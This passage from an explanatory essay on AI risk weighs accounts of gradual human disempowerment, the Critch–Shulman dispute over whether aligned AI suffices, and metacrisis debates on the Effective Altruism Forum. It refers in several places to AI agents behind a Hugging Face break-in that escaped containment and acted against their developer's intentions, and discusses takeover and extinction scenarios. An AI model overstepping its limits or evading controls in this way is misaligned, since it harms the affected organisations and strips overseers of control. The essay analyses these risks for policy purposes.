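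Researchers should look at whether specific repairs keep working and whether they cause new problems. After the Hugging Face break-in, companies can isolate their agents better without settling anything about wages or culture. The narrow account gains support if such repairs keep working, and the broad account gains support if they repeatedly create new dangers elsewhere, for example if governments respond to rogue agents by monitoring everybody's computers and then use the monitoring against their critics.

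### Would aligned AI be enough?

On the misalignment account, a reliable method of alignment would remove the main danger. Kulveit and colleagues say such a method is "not sufficient", because obedient systems can still replace people at work, in government and in friendship. The papal encyclical's complaint that a few people choose an AI system's morality leads to a similar conclusion.

Carl Shulman, a researcher who has written on AI races, disagreed when he discussed Critch's stories in 2021. He argued that honest and very capable AI advisers would warn leaders that competition was about to kill everyone, including the leaders themselves. The few governments that control most of the world's economic and military power could then agree to stop, just as they had avoided destroying one another with nuclear weapons. Shulman therefore thought that disasters like those in Critch's stories would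 require a serious failure of alignment.

Critch replied that each step might be too small to make leaders negotiate. A business culture focused only on output could spread within one country, make it slightly more productive than its rival, and push the rival to copy it. He put the chance that such a race would cause extinction this century at 10 per cent or more, compared with about 3 per cent at most for a takeover by one power. By 2024, in a passage that Kulveit and colleagues quote, he gave a chance of about 50 per cent that people would gradually hand over the Earth to AI and die out.

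Christiano doubted that ruthless competitors would gain ground so quickly. He estimated that if a group that cares about people reinvested 95 per cent of its income and everyone else reinvested 99 per cent, the group's share would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. With equal returns, the share would fall by a little under a third, which helps his case. But returns may not be equal. If the group earned 1 per cent a year and its rivals 3 per cent, its wealth relative to theirs would fall by about 86 per cent in a century. Something similar happened to English landowners during the Industrial Revolution, an example Kulveit and colleagues take from another writer.

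Much depends on whether leaders would see gradual disempowerment as more like nuclear war or climate change. Shulman's argument is strong for a danger that is sudden, visible and fatal to the leaders themselves. Governments have had good warnings about the climate for decades and have acted slowly, because the benefits of burning fuel come at once and the harm comes later. Cheap goods and helpful machines would also come before the harm, so Critch seems to have the better comparison, at least until the danger to life became plain.

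The case of the Hugging Face agents can't settle this dispute, because the agents were not aligned with what OpenAI intended. A better test would be an organisation whose AI systems had followed instructions faithfully for years. If its leaders used accurate warnings to keep people in important roles, Shulman's view would gain support. If they read the warnings but replaced people anyway because a rival had done so, alignment would look insufficient.

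### What should people do first if time is short?

In January 2023 someone asked on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people trying to do the most good with limited money and time, why its members ignored Schmachtenberger and the metacrisis. Several people replied that the idea was vague. One had found mostly videos and little writing that defined it. Another wanted specific problems paired with solutions backed by good evidence, such as a change in voting methods.

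Others thought the diagnosis was partly right but saw little they could do about it. One called coordination problems underrated, but compared changing society's incentives to swimming upstream. He said he would probably make this work his top priority if he expected powerful AI to take longer. Another agreed that many problems feed into one another but expected AI to become dangerous sooner than the other problems. A defender of the metacrisis idea answered that saving lives achieves little if the systems that support life are failing, and gave a 50% chance that civilisation would permanently lose much of its capacity within 30 years.

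A later post on the same forum, *Metacrisis as a Framework for AI Governance*, argues that the two groups already agree that AI is an especially serious danger, that it will interact with other dangers, and that competition causes part of the risk. The post suggests that AI governance researchers should pay more attention to how AI worsens other threats and whether economic and political institutions serve people at all. But it acknowledges that writers on the metacrisis rarely discuss government or company policy in detail. This concedes much of the critics' case, because officials with two years to act need a policy.

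Some simple arithmetic illustrates the critics' point about time. Suppose better technical controls would remove 30 per cent of the danger from AI and have a 50 per cent chance of working soon, which gives an average reduction of 15 per cent. Suppose also that a reform of economic incentives would remove 60 per cent and has a 40 per cent chance of success, but takes 20 years. Its average reduction is 24 per cent if people have 20 years and zero if they don't. Someone who could fund only one should choose the reform if she thinks the chance of having 20 years is above 62.5 per cent.

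These figures are invented, and most societies can afford to do both. The sum also leaves out the possibility that controls might give a reform the time it needs. Kulveit and colleagues describe their own proposals for limiting AI's influence mostly as stopgaps that might prepare the way for something better. Some measures serve both purposes. A law that made every company prove it could contain its agents before testing them would address the faults behind the Hugging Face break-in. It would also stop careful companies from falling behind careless ones.

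OpenAI responded much faster than any reform could. Axios reported in August that the company had paused part of its training for two weeks, and in September that Senator Josh Hawley had opened an inquiry. People who put technical work first should reconsider if later agents keep escaping improved controls because companies won't allow enough time to test them. Those who put social reform first should reconsider if those controls hold for several generations of more capable models, while competition and liability laws take longer to pass than the models take to build.
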